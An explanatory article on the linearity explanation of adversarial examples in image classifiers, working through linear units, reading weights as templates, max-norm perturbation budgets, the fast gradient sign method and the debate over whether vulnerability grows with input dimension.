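# The linearity explanation of adversarial examples and what it means for reading a unit's weights

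## What is a linear unit, and what does it mean to read its weights?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed one account of why such inputs exist, the linearity explanation, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that neural networks behave almost like plain weighted sums, and that a weighted sum over thousands of inputs can respond strongly to many tiny changes at once. Other researchers have disputed the argument ever since. The explanation also matters for interpretability research, which tries to understand a trained network from the inside, sometimes by looking directly at its weights, the numbers set by training. The simplest place to start reading weights is a single linear unit.

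### A weighted sum and a threshold

A linear unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, the bias:

$$z = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

A unit with weights −1, 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 could take as inputs the brightnesses of three neighbouring pixels in a row, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If the pixels are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the output is −0.1 + 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.0. If all three pixels are 0.9, the output is −0.5. A dark pixel between two bright ones, say 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, gives −2.0.

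If we treat every positive output as "thin bright line" and every other output as "no line", the unit is already a small classifier that crudely detects lines. The input patterns whose output is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two classes, however many inputs the unit has.

*Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), applies the same arithmetic to colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. Ten units take that list as input, and each uses its own 3,072 weights to compute the score for one class, such as cat or ship. The lecture also presents linear classifiers as the building blocks of neural networks. In a network, many units that take the same inputs form a layer, and their outputs become the inputs of the next layer.

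Stacking alone achieves nothing, however. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum: $W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$, so a hundred purely linear layers can do no more than one. Something nonlinear has to come between them. The usual choice for a long time has been the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

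Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that networks with ReLUs performed at least as well as networks with the hyperbolic tangent, a smoother S-shaped function, and that many of the ReLU units output exactly zero on a given input. With a ReLU attached, the three-pixel unit outputs 1.0 for the thin line and 0 for the other two inputs. A unit "fires" when its output is above zero.

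Adding a ReLU changes a linear unit only slightly. Above the threshold, the output is still the weighted sum w·x + b, so this sum determines when the unit fires and how strongly. A whole network can still be nonlinear, because different units switch on for different inputs. Much of the dispute over the linearity explanation is about how nonlinear real networks are.

### Reading the weights

A person who sees only the weights −1, 2, −1 can guess that the unit responds to a bright middle with dark on both sides. This pattern is the template. The guess is a weight-based reading, which is a prediction of what a unit responds to, made from its weights without running it on any data.

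To read a unit's 3,072 weights, people arrange them as an image and look at it. This makes mathematical sense because, among all inputs of the same size (the same sum of squares), the one proportional to the weights gives the largest weighted sum. So a picture of the weights is, up to brightness and contrast, a picture of the input that gives the unit its largest output.

That input need not look like anything in the world. In slides for a University of Michigan course, Johnson (2022) points out that the horse template learned by a linear classifier has two heads, because the classifier has only one template per category and horses in photographs face both ways.

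People also disagree about what they see in a unit's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and showed its weights in a figure. They judged the pattern of plus and minus signs "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having anything to do with the two digits. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, saw the weights in the same figure as an average 3 minus an average 7.

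Deeper in a network, the template is no longer a simple picture. First-layer weights attach directly to pixels, so they make sense as images. A deeper unit takes its inputs from other units, and a large weight there means little until someone has worked out what the unit at the other end responds to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program, which an engineer might take apart without having the source code. Weights can be read once the inputs are understood. In one image classifier, for example, they found a car detector whose weights favour windows above wheels. They mostly looked at the largest weights because there are too many small ones to inspect, and they said they did not know how much the small ones matter.

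Reading weights leaves a lot of room for impressions, so it is best to treat a reading as a prediction and check it. The reading of the three-pixel unit predicts that the unit will fire on a bright line and stay silent on an evenly lit patch, and it does. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how networks change during training, argues more generally that an interpretation that identifies a real mechanism should predict behaviour on inputs unlike the ones that suggested it.

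In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) built this check into a tool called WeightLens. The tool uses the weights of a language model, and of a helper network that approximates some of its layers, to list the words that should activate a given feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. It then runs the model on those words and drops the ones that don't activate the feature.

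Checks of this kind can be hard to pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when single weights matter. They set a weight to zero, noted where in a text the language model's predictions shifted, and had a second language model write short rules for those places. A rule passed only if restoring the weight where the rule applied brought back most of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else did not. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, 12% of the sampled weights had a rule that passed on the text it came from, and 0.4% had one that passed a stricter standard across ten new stretches of text. For a model whose training had set about 99% of the weights to zero, the two figures for the remaining weights were 37% and 15%. These rules came from watching a model run, so they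 are not weight-based readings, but descriptions based on weights should be tested at least as strictly.

Researchers more often study a unit by running the network on a large dataset, collecting the inputs that activate the unit most, and describing what those inputs have in common. Someone who reads the weights instead uses them to predict how the unit will respond to inputs that nobody has tried.

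The main advantage of reading weights is that the weights and bias determine a unit's weighted sum for every possible input, while a collection of strongly activating examples covers only inputs in the dataset. This matters for safety. *Weight Oracles* (2026), a proposal to have language models interpret the weights of other networks, points out that activation-based methods cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless the investigator knows which inputs to probe. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) also notes that activation-based methods for image models need large collections of pictures, which reading weights does not require.

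Reading weights can reveal what a network has learned. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) worked on a public puzzle in which contestants had to find the secret rule that an image classifier had learned. The rule was whether an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. An earlier solution had required the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues recovered the rule from weights alone, but they had to train a type of network that is easier to decompose.

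Still, only the full list of weights has this coverage, and a person's reading of the list is a summary. The difference hardly matters with three weights, since anyone can do the sum, but it matters a great deal with 3,072, because people can't remember that many numbers and remember the template instead.

### The perturbation budget, and the paper that started it

To say that a change is "slight", one has to fix a limit. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, and unless stated otherwise it limits the most that any single input may change. If $x$ is the original and $\tilde{x}$ the altered version, then

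$$\max_i |\tilde{x}_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Mathematicians call this way of measuring a change the max norm. Goodfellow and colleagues chose it because storing images with eight bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over smaller differences. In their best-known demonstration, on the image classifier GoogLeNet, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after the network converts the pixels. On handwritten digits they allowed a change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easily visible. They defended this on the grounds that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

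Tanay and Griffin call the max norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, and they have a point. A change of ε to one corner pixel and a change of ε to every pixel have the same max norm, although no viewer would rate them as equal.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation procedure to search near a correctly classified image for one that the network would misclassify, and they reliably found one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people could not see the difference between the two images. Other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data, often misclassified the altered images too.

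In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues also compared the images that most excite a single unit with those that most excite a random combination of units. Both sets looked equally meaningful. They concluded that, in the upper layers of a network, there is no distinction between individual units and random combinations of them. If so, there is no more reason to interpret a single unit than any random combination.

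That comparison relied on looking at pictures, and a later measurement was evidence against it. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and counted how many distinct visual concepts matched the activity of at least one unit. When they applied a random rotation, which turns each unit into a mixture of all the units, the count fell by 80%. The rotation removed much of the match between single units and concepts without losing any information, since the next layer could undo it.

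The nonlinearity seems to cause that match. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the individual units special directions, and a purely linear layer has no such directions. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test on image networks with no activation function at the layer in question, and the rotation did not reduce interpretability. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 200 individual units in Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. They also suspect that the nonlinearity is why single units give such a compact description.

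So the strong form of the 2013 claim has not held up, and it makes sense to ask what a single unit responds to. But all of this evidence comes from running networks on data, so it leaves open whether anyone could have found the answers by reading the weights.

Szegedy and colleagues offered little more than a suggestion about the cause of adversarial examples. They proposed that these inputs might sit in "pockets" of extremely low probability, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet scattered so densely that one lies close to nearly every ordinary image. They compared these inputs to the rational numbers. A number picked at random from the real line is practically certain to be irrational, but there are rationals arbitrarily close to it.

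Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a toy classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong, so it would score perfectly on a random test, but an arbitrarily small change to the input would be enough to make it fail. They then asked why training would ever produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had offered only the strong nonlinearity of deep networks as an explanation.

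One result in the 2013 paper already counted against this idea. Plain linear classifiers also had adversarial examples, and a linear unit has a single flat boundary, so it has no pockets. A year later, Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, and colleagues including Szegedy proposed the linearity explanation as a replacement. If weighted sums are enough to produce the errors, pockets aren't needed to explain them.

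That would be simpler, but it raises a problem for anyone who reads weights. The three-pixel unit fires on a thin bright line, and a person can see why. A unit with 3,072 inputs may have an equally clear template and still respond to a change spread too thinly across all of them for anyone to notice. If so, it is unclear what a person learns by reading its weights.

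## How do many tiny input changes add up to a large response?

Suppose someone wants to push the output of a linear unit as high as possible, and the perturbation budget lets them move each input by at most ε. Let η (the Greek letter eta) stand for the list of changes, one per input. A linear unit only multiplies and adds, so the effect of the changes separates cleanly from the original output:

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot \eta$$

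Only the last term depends on the changes. It is the sum $w_1\eta_1 + w_2\eta_2 + \dots + w_n\eta_n$, and its parts don't interact, so the best strategy is to maximise each part separately. An input with a positive weight should go up by the full ε, and an input with a negative weight should go down by the full ε. Either way that input adds $\varepsilon|w_i|$ to the output, and no permitted change could make it add more. The best change is therefore

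$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

where sign(w) replaces every positive weight with +1 and every negative weight with −1. The output rises by

$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The symbol $\lVert w \rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Reversing every sign in η lowers the output by the same amount.

Goodfellow and colleagues based the linearity explanation on this result. Their formula for η omits ε, although the growth they then state includes it. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018), MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, gives the complete version.

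The formula for η does not include the original input x, so the same pattern is the best change for every image. It doesn't include the sizes of the weights either, so an input with a tiny weight moves just as far as an input with a large one. Thousands of tiny weights can therefore make up most of the sum.

For the three-pixel unit with weights −1, 2 and −1, the absolute weights add up to 4. Changing each pixel by up to 0.02 can therefore move the output by up to 0.08, which is small compared with the output of 1.0 that a thin bright line gives.

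### Ten thousand inputs

A unit that receives a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Suppose each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is again 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Each pixel can now contribute only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but if all 10,000 pixels move in the direction their weights favour, the output rises by 2. Getting the same rise from whole pixels would require switching 200 of them between black and white, each in the correct direction. The coordinated small changes add up to a large response because their contributions all have the same sign.

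Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02. The picture changes by exactly as much as before. Each pixel still contributes 0.0002, but half of the contributions are positive and half negative, give or take, and they mostly cancel. The average shift in the output is zero. The typical shift is not quite zero, because coin tosses rarely split exactly evenly. For independent contributions, the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of their number, which here gives

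$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0002 = 0.02$$

The coordinated change therefore shifts the output 100 times as much as a typical random one, and 100 is the square root of the number of inputs. Fewer than one in a million random changes would shift the output by 0.1 or more. A shift of 2 would require all 10,000 tosses to match the signs of the coordinated change.

An attacker can get many of the signs wrong and still shift the output substantially. With 60% of the signs right, 6,000 pixels push the output up and 4,000 push it down, so the net shift is 0.4, still twenty times the typical random shift.

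Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied another kind of partial coordination in *Robustness of classifiers*. Their "semi-random" attacker uses the most harmful combination of m randomly chosen patterns. They proved that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, this attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as an unrestricted attacker needs, measured by Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. With purely random noise, m is 1 and the factor is about $\sqrt{d}$, as in the coin-toss example.

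The ratio of 100 also depends on the weights all being the same size. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the ratio for weights of any kind. For a max-norm budget it is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\lVert w \rVert_1}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights. If only one weight differs from zero, the ratio is 1, and coordination gains nothing because there is nothing to coordinate. If the weights point in a random direction, the ratio settles at about 0.8 times the square root of the number of inputs, or 80 for the 10,000-pixel unit. So the weights don't have to be equal for coordination to matter. There just have to be many that count.

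### The budget does some of the work

The largest possible rise in the weighted sum also depends on how one measures the size of a change. It equals ε times the dual norm of the weights, which *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) defines as the largest absolute value that the weighted sum can reach over all inputs of size 1 or less. The dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values, which gives $\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$ again. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and under a Euclidean limit the best change is proportional to the weights. If the limit is on the total size of all the changes, it is best to change only the input with the largest weight. A total of 0.02 would then raise the 10,000-pixel unit's response by only 0.0002.

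Tiny changes add up to a large response only when the limit on the perturbation lets a great many inputs change at once. The coordinated change in the example is tiny in the max norm, but the pixel changes total 200.

To change a classifier's answer, a change to the input must cancel the original output, so the budget ε must exceed $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert_1$. If the 10,000-pixel unit has an output of 1, a budget slightly above 0.01 is enough. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) use a change of twice the minimum size, which exactly reverses the output of a linear classifier without a bias. They note that the necessary change is likely to be small if the weights are chosen randomly and the input has many components and a moderate Euclidean length.

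Changing the input can change a classifier's answer without making it wrong. Petersen and Zech consider a case where the correct rule is also linear, with its own weights, and the attacker's change is limited in Euclidean norm. They show that an adversarial example exists whenever the input lies farther from the correct boundary than from the classifier's boundary. One can exist even when that condition fails, if the two sets of weights point in sufficiently different directions. But if the classifier has learned exactly the correct weights, any change that crosses its boundary also changes the right answer, so no adversarial example exists. The sum $\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$ therefore measures only how strongly the unit responds. Deciding whether the response is a mistake takes a separate judgement, usually by a person looking at the picture.

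### "Accidental steganography"

Goodfellow and colleagues write the result in terms of the average absolute weight, m, and the number of inputs, n. The absolute weights add up to mn, so the output grows by εmn, which in the example is 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. They wrote it this way to draw attention to n. The max norm of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, while the effect can grow in proportion to n. This requires the average absolute weight to stay about the same when inputs are added, and researchers dispute whether it does in trained networks.

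"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes the effect as a sort of "accidental steganography". Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a text in the least significant bits of a photograph. Someone who knows where to look can extract the message, even though the photograph is a much stronger signal. A linear unit does something similar by accident. Its output depends only on how well the input lines up with its weights, so a faint signal that lines up perfectly can affect the output more than a strong one that doesn't.

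In the 10,000-pixel unit, the small change can affect the output more than the picture does. Suppose the picture's pixels have a brightness of about 0.5, which is 25 times the change of 0.02. If the pattern of plus and minus signs in the weights is unrelated to the picture, the picture's contributions mostly cancel, like coin tosses, and typically add up to about 0.5 in size. The change contributes 2, so it accounts for most of the output even though the viewer sees almost nothing but the picture. Training aligns the weights with real pictures to some extent, so the imbalance should be smaller in a useful classifier.

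### Two experiments on linear classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the derivation on the classifier they had trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It was a logistic regression, which is a linear unit whose output passes through an S-shaped function to become a probability. They shifted every pixel by 0.25, in the direction of its weight's sign for one digit and in the opposite direction for the other. The error rate rose from 1.6% on the unaltered images to 99%.

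For this classifier the attack is exact, meaning that no other attack with the same max-norm budget could have done more harm to any of the digits. The S-shaped function always rises with the weighted sum, so the change that moves the sum the most also does the most damage to the probability. The experiment clearly demonstrates the effect of coordinating many small changes, but it doesn't demonstrate an invisible attack, because the digits have only 784 pixels. A coordinated change to 784 inputs can be at most 28 times as strong as a typical random one.

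In a blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2015) tried the same idea on colour photographs. He shrank 1.2 million ImageNet images to 64 by 64 pixels, which leaves 12,288 numbers per image, and trained a linear classifier with one set of weights for each of 1,000 classes. To make the classifier label an image as a goldfish, he added a small fraction of the goldfish weights to the image. Adding the weights themselves, rather than their signs, raises the goldfish score as much as possible for a change of a given Euclidean length.

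In Karpathy's example, the classifier had labelled a picture "kit fox". After he added a small amount of the goldfish weights to the picture, the classifier labelled it "goldfish" with high confidence. The weights for "school bus" could distort the picture in the same way. The method worked equally well when it started from random noise.

The classifier was very poor. It picked the right class for about 3% of images, thirty times better than chance, and "kit fox" was itself a mistake. Fooling it is less impressive than fooling a classifier that gets 98.4% of digits right, and Karpathy acknowledged that the examples have less impact than those for deep networks. The experiment adds photographs and a comparison between differently trained weights.

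He varied the strength of regularization, a training penalty that keeps the weights small. Strong regularization gave smooth, pleasant-looking templates and made the classifier harder to fool, but the classifier whose templates he displayed was right only 1.6% of the time. His best classifier was right 3.0% of the time and had noisier weights. One with very little regularization was right 2.8% of the time, but it assigned images altered to fool it to the wrong class with 100% confidence, even though they were virtually indistinguishable from the originals.

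Smaller weights can only be part of the reason the smooth templates are harder to fool. Karpathy's intuition was that smaller weights force an attacker to change the image more to move the score. But halving all the weights and biases also halves every score, so exactly the same change to the image still flips the answer, and the classifier only becomes less confident. The smooth templates must also differ in shape, so that ordinary images produce larger differences between class scores relative to the size of the weights.

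The post also includes an example small enough to check by hand. A unit has ten inputs, with sizes from 1 to 5, and ten weights of +1 or −1. Its output is −3, which the S-shaped function turns into a probability of about 5% for class 1. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by 5, to 2, and the probability to 88%. A step of 0.5 is not tiny, but with 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, a step of 0.0005 would produce the same rise.

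### Why random noise does so little

The same arithmetic explains why classifiers that fail on adversarial examples can cope well with noisy images. Camera noise is unrelated to the weights, so its contributions cancel. Rounding behaves in much the same way. Storing an image with fewer brightness levels slightly changes nearly every pixel, but the changes aren't coordinated, and Franceschi and colleagues found that image classifiers tolerate them, as their analysis predicts.

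Szegedy and colleagues had already compared adversarial changes with random noise in 2013, using linear classifiers of handwritten digits and measuring size as the root-mean-square change per pixel. For the classifier with the weakest weight penalty, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.062 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 gave an error rate of 5.0%, no worse than the 6.7% on the unaltered training images. Noise of size 0.3, nearly five times the size of the adversarial change, gave an error rate of 15.6%. With noise of size 1, the digits were hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

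*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a constructed task and the most robust linear classifier that makes no errors on it. The size of the smallest harmful change stays at 0.1 however many inputs there are, but the classifier tolerates more random noise as the number of inputs grows. With 2,500 inputs, it tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest harmful change.

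So testing a classifier with random noise is a poor way to predict how it will respond to a coordinated change. It could classify a million noisy pictures correctly without being tested on anything close to the worst case.

### The same step on a network

In a network with nonlinear layers, there is no single list of weights from the inputs to the output. There is a substitute, though. During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the network's output is for a given input x and its correct label y. One can ask how fast the loss rises when a single input increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. The answers for all the inputs form a list called the gradient, written $\nabla_x J$, where J is the loss. For a small change η,

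$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the changes plus a constant, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best change under a max-norm budget is therefore the one from before, with w replaced:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in one step. If the linear approximation of the loss holds across the whole step, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

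The method is fast because computing the gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same backward computation, called backpropagation, to find how the loss depends on the weights, and then adjusts them. Karpathy describes the attack as ordinary training turned around, in which the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

For the classifier of 3s and 7s, the gradient is the list of weights multiplied by a single number, so FGSM adds or subtracts ε·sign(w). For a linear classifier with ten classes, the gradient mixes the weights of all ten classes in proportions that depend on the image. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, FGSM with ε at 0.25 still made a linear classifier of all ten digits misclassify 99.9% of its test images.

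In a deep network, the gradient can also change between x and x + η, and then the signs computed at x are no longer the best ones. Mądry and colleagues advise strongly against relying on FGSM for this reason. They recommend projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the input back to the limit if it has gone more than ε from x. How well FGSM's single step works is therefore a clue to how nearly linear a network is, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it as evidence for their explanation.

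FGSM also gave them a way to test an obvious defence, adding random noise to the training images so that the model learns to ignore small changes. This should help very little. In the 10,000-pixel example, noise of ±0.02 typically shifts the output by only 0.02, so a noisy training image is hardly any harder than a clean one, and about half of the time it is slightly easier. Training on noisy images therefore does almost nothing to protect the model against the shift of 2 that coordinated changes of the same size produce. For random noise to shift the output that far, each pixel would have to move by ±2, which is twice the range from black to white.

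Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits in which they had randomly moved each pixel up or down by ε, and another on digits with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. Under an FGSM attack, the first network misclassified 86.2% of the altered digits and the second misclassified 90.4%. A network of the same kind trained without noise misclassified 89.4%.

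## Does the effect grow with the number of inputs?

The coordinated change adds ε‖w‖₁ to a unit's output, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this sum can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, n. Tanay and Griffin replied that the unit's output on an unaltered image grows too, since it is also a sum of n products. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as n rises, both sums grow in proportion to n and their ratio stays constant. An attack that shifts the output by 5% on a small image would then shift it by 5% on a large one, so extra inputs would not make the classifier easier to fool.

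They tested this by enlarging the handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added a little random noise to the digits of both sizes. For each size they trained a linear support vector machine, a linear classifier fitted to keep its boundary far from the training examples. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of the unaltered digits, and their templates looked alike.

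Tanay and Griffin then moved the digits along the weights until the classifier got 99% of them wrong. The change had a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. The larger change was spread over far more pixels, so the typical change per pixel was similar, at 0.164 for the small digits and 0.155 for the large ones on a scale from 0 to 1. If vulnerability had grown in proportion to the number of pixels, the large digits would have needed a change of only about 0.003 per pixel.

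### When the ratio stays constant

We can check the objection on the unit with 10,000 weights of ±0.01. The best attack adds 2 to this unit's output. For simplicity, we suppose that every input is either +1 or −1.

If the signs of the inputs are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the ordinary output is typically about 1 in size, and the attack adds 2. If every input has the same sign as its weight, the ordinary output is 100, so the attack adds only 2%.

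If the unit has four times as many inputs and the weights stay at 0.01, the attack adds 8. For unrelated inputs, the ordinary output only doubles, to about 2, so the attack is twice as large relative to the output as before. For perfectly matched inputs, the ordinary output rises to 400, so the attack still adds 2%. Tanay and Griffin's objection therefore holds for perfectly matched inputs but not for unrelated ones.

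Useful classifiers fall somewhere in between. If 55% of the inputs match their weights, the 10,000-input unit outputs 10, and an attacker needs an ε of 0.1 to cancel that. As long as the share stays at 55%, the attacker needs the same ε for an image of any size. This seems to be the case for a digit template, which matches an enlarged 3 about as well as the original. But a unit with a constant share is still easy to attack if that share is close to 50%. At 50.5%, an ε of 0.01 is enough to cancel the average output, however many inputs there are.

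### Weights that shrink as inputs are added

These sums all keep the weights at 0.01, but in real networks the typical weight shrinks as a unit gets more inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that Goodfellow and colleagues had overlooked this. Once this shrinkage is included, vulnerability should grow with the square root of n.

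Their argument starts with a single unit connected to every pixel. Before training, its weights are random numbers. The usual rule for choosing their size keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass from layer to layer, and this requires the variance of each weight to be inversely proportional to the number of inputs. A typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, so

$$\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 \approx \varepsilon \times n \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

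The example unit already follows this rule, since $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$ is 0.01. With 40,000 inputs its weights would be 0.005, and the attack would add 4 instead of the 8 it would add if the weights stayed at 0.01. The output on an unrelated input would still be about 1.

The attack's effect would stop growing with the number of inputs, n, only if the weights shrank in proportion to 1/n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that starting with smaller weights would not work, because the signal would die out on its way through a deep network and training would fail.

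They proved that whole networks behave the same way just after initialisation. In a network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights, and the theorem says that the sum of the absolute values of its entries grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The number and width of the layers make no difference. The theorem covers networks of ReLU units under these assumptions:

- Each ReLU outputs zero half of the time, independently of the weights.
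- The units form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- Each weight has an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights of the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Every input reaches the output through the same mix of paths.

In the proof, the gradient for one input is the sum, over every open path from that input to the output, of the product of the weights along the path. Wider layers create more paths, but each path's product is smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly. This leaves an average squared gradient of 1/n for each input, so a typical entry is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, and the sizes of all n entries add up to about $\sqrt{n}$.

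Convolutional networks, which slide one small set of weights across the whole image, meet the last assumption except near the image's edges. The theorem doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Average pooling, which shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring values, is an exception because its fixed weights are proportional to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$. In theory, the effect would not grow in a network that used only average pooling to shrink its images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained such networks and found them harder to fool than networks that shrank images in other ways, but not as hard as the theory predicted.

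The theorem is about how steeply the loss rises, not how far an image is from the boundary. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) bounds that distance for networks with random weights. If such a network has $n$ inputs, then with high probability an attacker must change the input vector by at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length, up to logarithmic factors, to change the label. Before training, then, vulnerability grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, up to the same factors.

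### Enlarged photographs

The assumptions about random weights stop being true once training begins, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and enlarged the images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. The largest version has 64 times as many inputs as the original but no more information. They trained convolutional networks on each size, keeping the number of parameters the same. Some were trained without adversarial training and others with various strengths of it, where the network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of one brightness step.

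After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute gradients on test images still rose in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the networks became easier to fool as $n$ grew. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at all four sizes. Adversarial training made the rise less steep, and at high strength eliminated it. Accuracy hardly changed at low strengths, but began to fall at about the strength where the dependence on image size had nearly disappeared.

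A separate experiment on the original small images used networks trained with several defences, each at various strengths, and allowed attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradients predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever defence was used, so for changes this small, gradient size is a good substitute for measuring vulnerability directly.

As training went on, the gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images. On training images, they also stopped depending on image size, even without adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network tends to return to its large initial gradients away from the images it was trained on.

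In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva, Tanay and colleagues (2019) instead blamed batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's weighted sums to a standard average and spread across a batch of training images. The networks trained on enlarged photographs had all used it. When Galloway and colleagues removed it and used weight decay (a penalty on large weights), vulnerability no longer depended on the number of inputs. Batch normalisation also increased vulnerability at a fixed image size. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one network's ordinary accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered its accuracy under a max-norm attack from 27% to 10%.

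### What happens to a copied pixel

Tanay and Griffin found that the effect did not grow when they enlarged images of digits, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it grew with $\sqrt{n}$ when they enlarged photographs. Neither enlargement added information. The following argument may reconcile the two results, but it is inferred from the arithmetic, and neither group tested it.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on some pixel, and we replace that pixel with two copies. The copies are equal on every enlarged image, so only the sum of their weights affects the output. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same output as the original, and so do weights of 3 and −2. But an attacker can change the copies separately. If each copy can change by at most a fixed amount, the largest possible change in the output is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 for the first pair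 and 5 for the second. The attacker can therefore change the second unit's output five times as much, even though both units give the same output on every unaltered image.

If a weight is split equally among k copies of an input, each copy gets 1/k of it and ‖w‖₁ doesn't change. A penalty on squared weights favours this split. For example, the weights 0.5 and 0.5 have the same sum as 3 and −2, but their squares add up to 0.5 rather than 13. The linear support vector machine has such a penalty, so its vulnerability per pixel should stay about constant, as Tanay and Griffin found.

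A network trained without a penalty starts with different random weights on the copies. Since the copies always carry the same value, each step of ordinary gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount. Training makes the sum of these weights useful but doesn't remove the initial differences between them. Those differences are about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, where n now counts every copy, so together they contribute about $\sqrt{n}$ to ‖w‖₁. Weight decay would shrink them, which fits what Galloway and colleagues found.

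This is exact only for a unit with a separate weight for every pixel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which had no more weights for large images than for small ones, so for those networks it is only an analogy.

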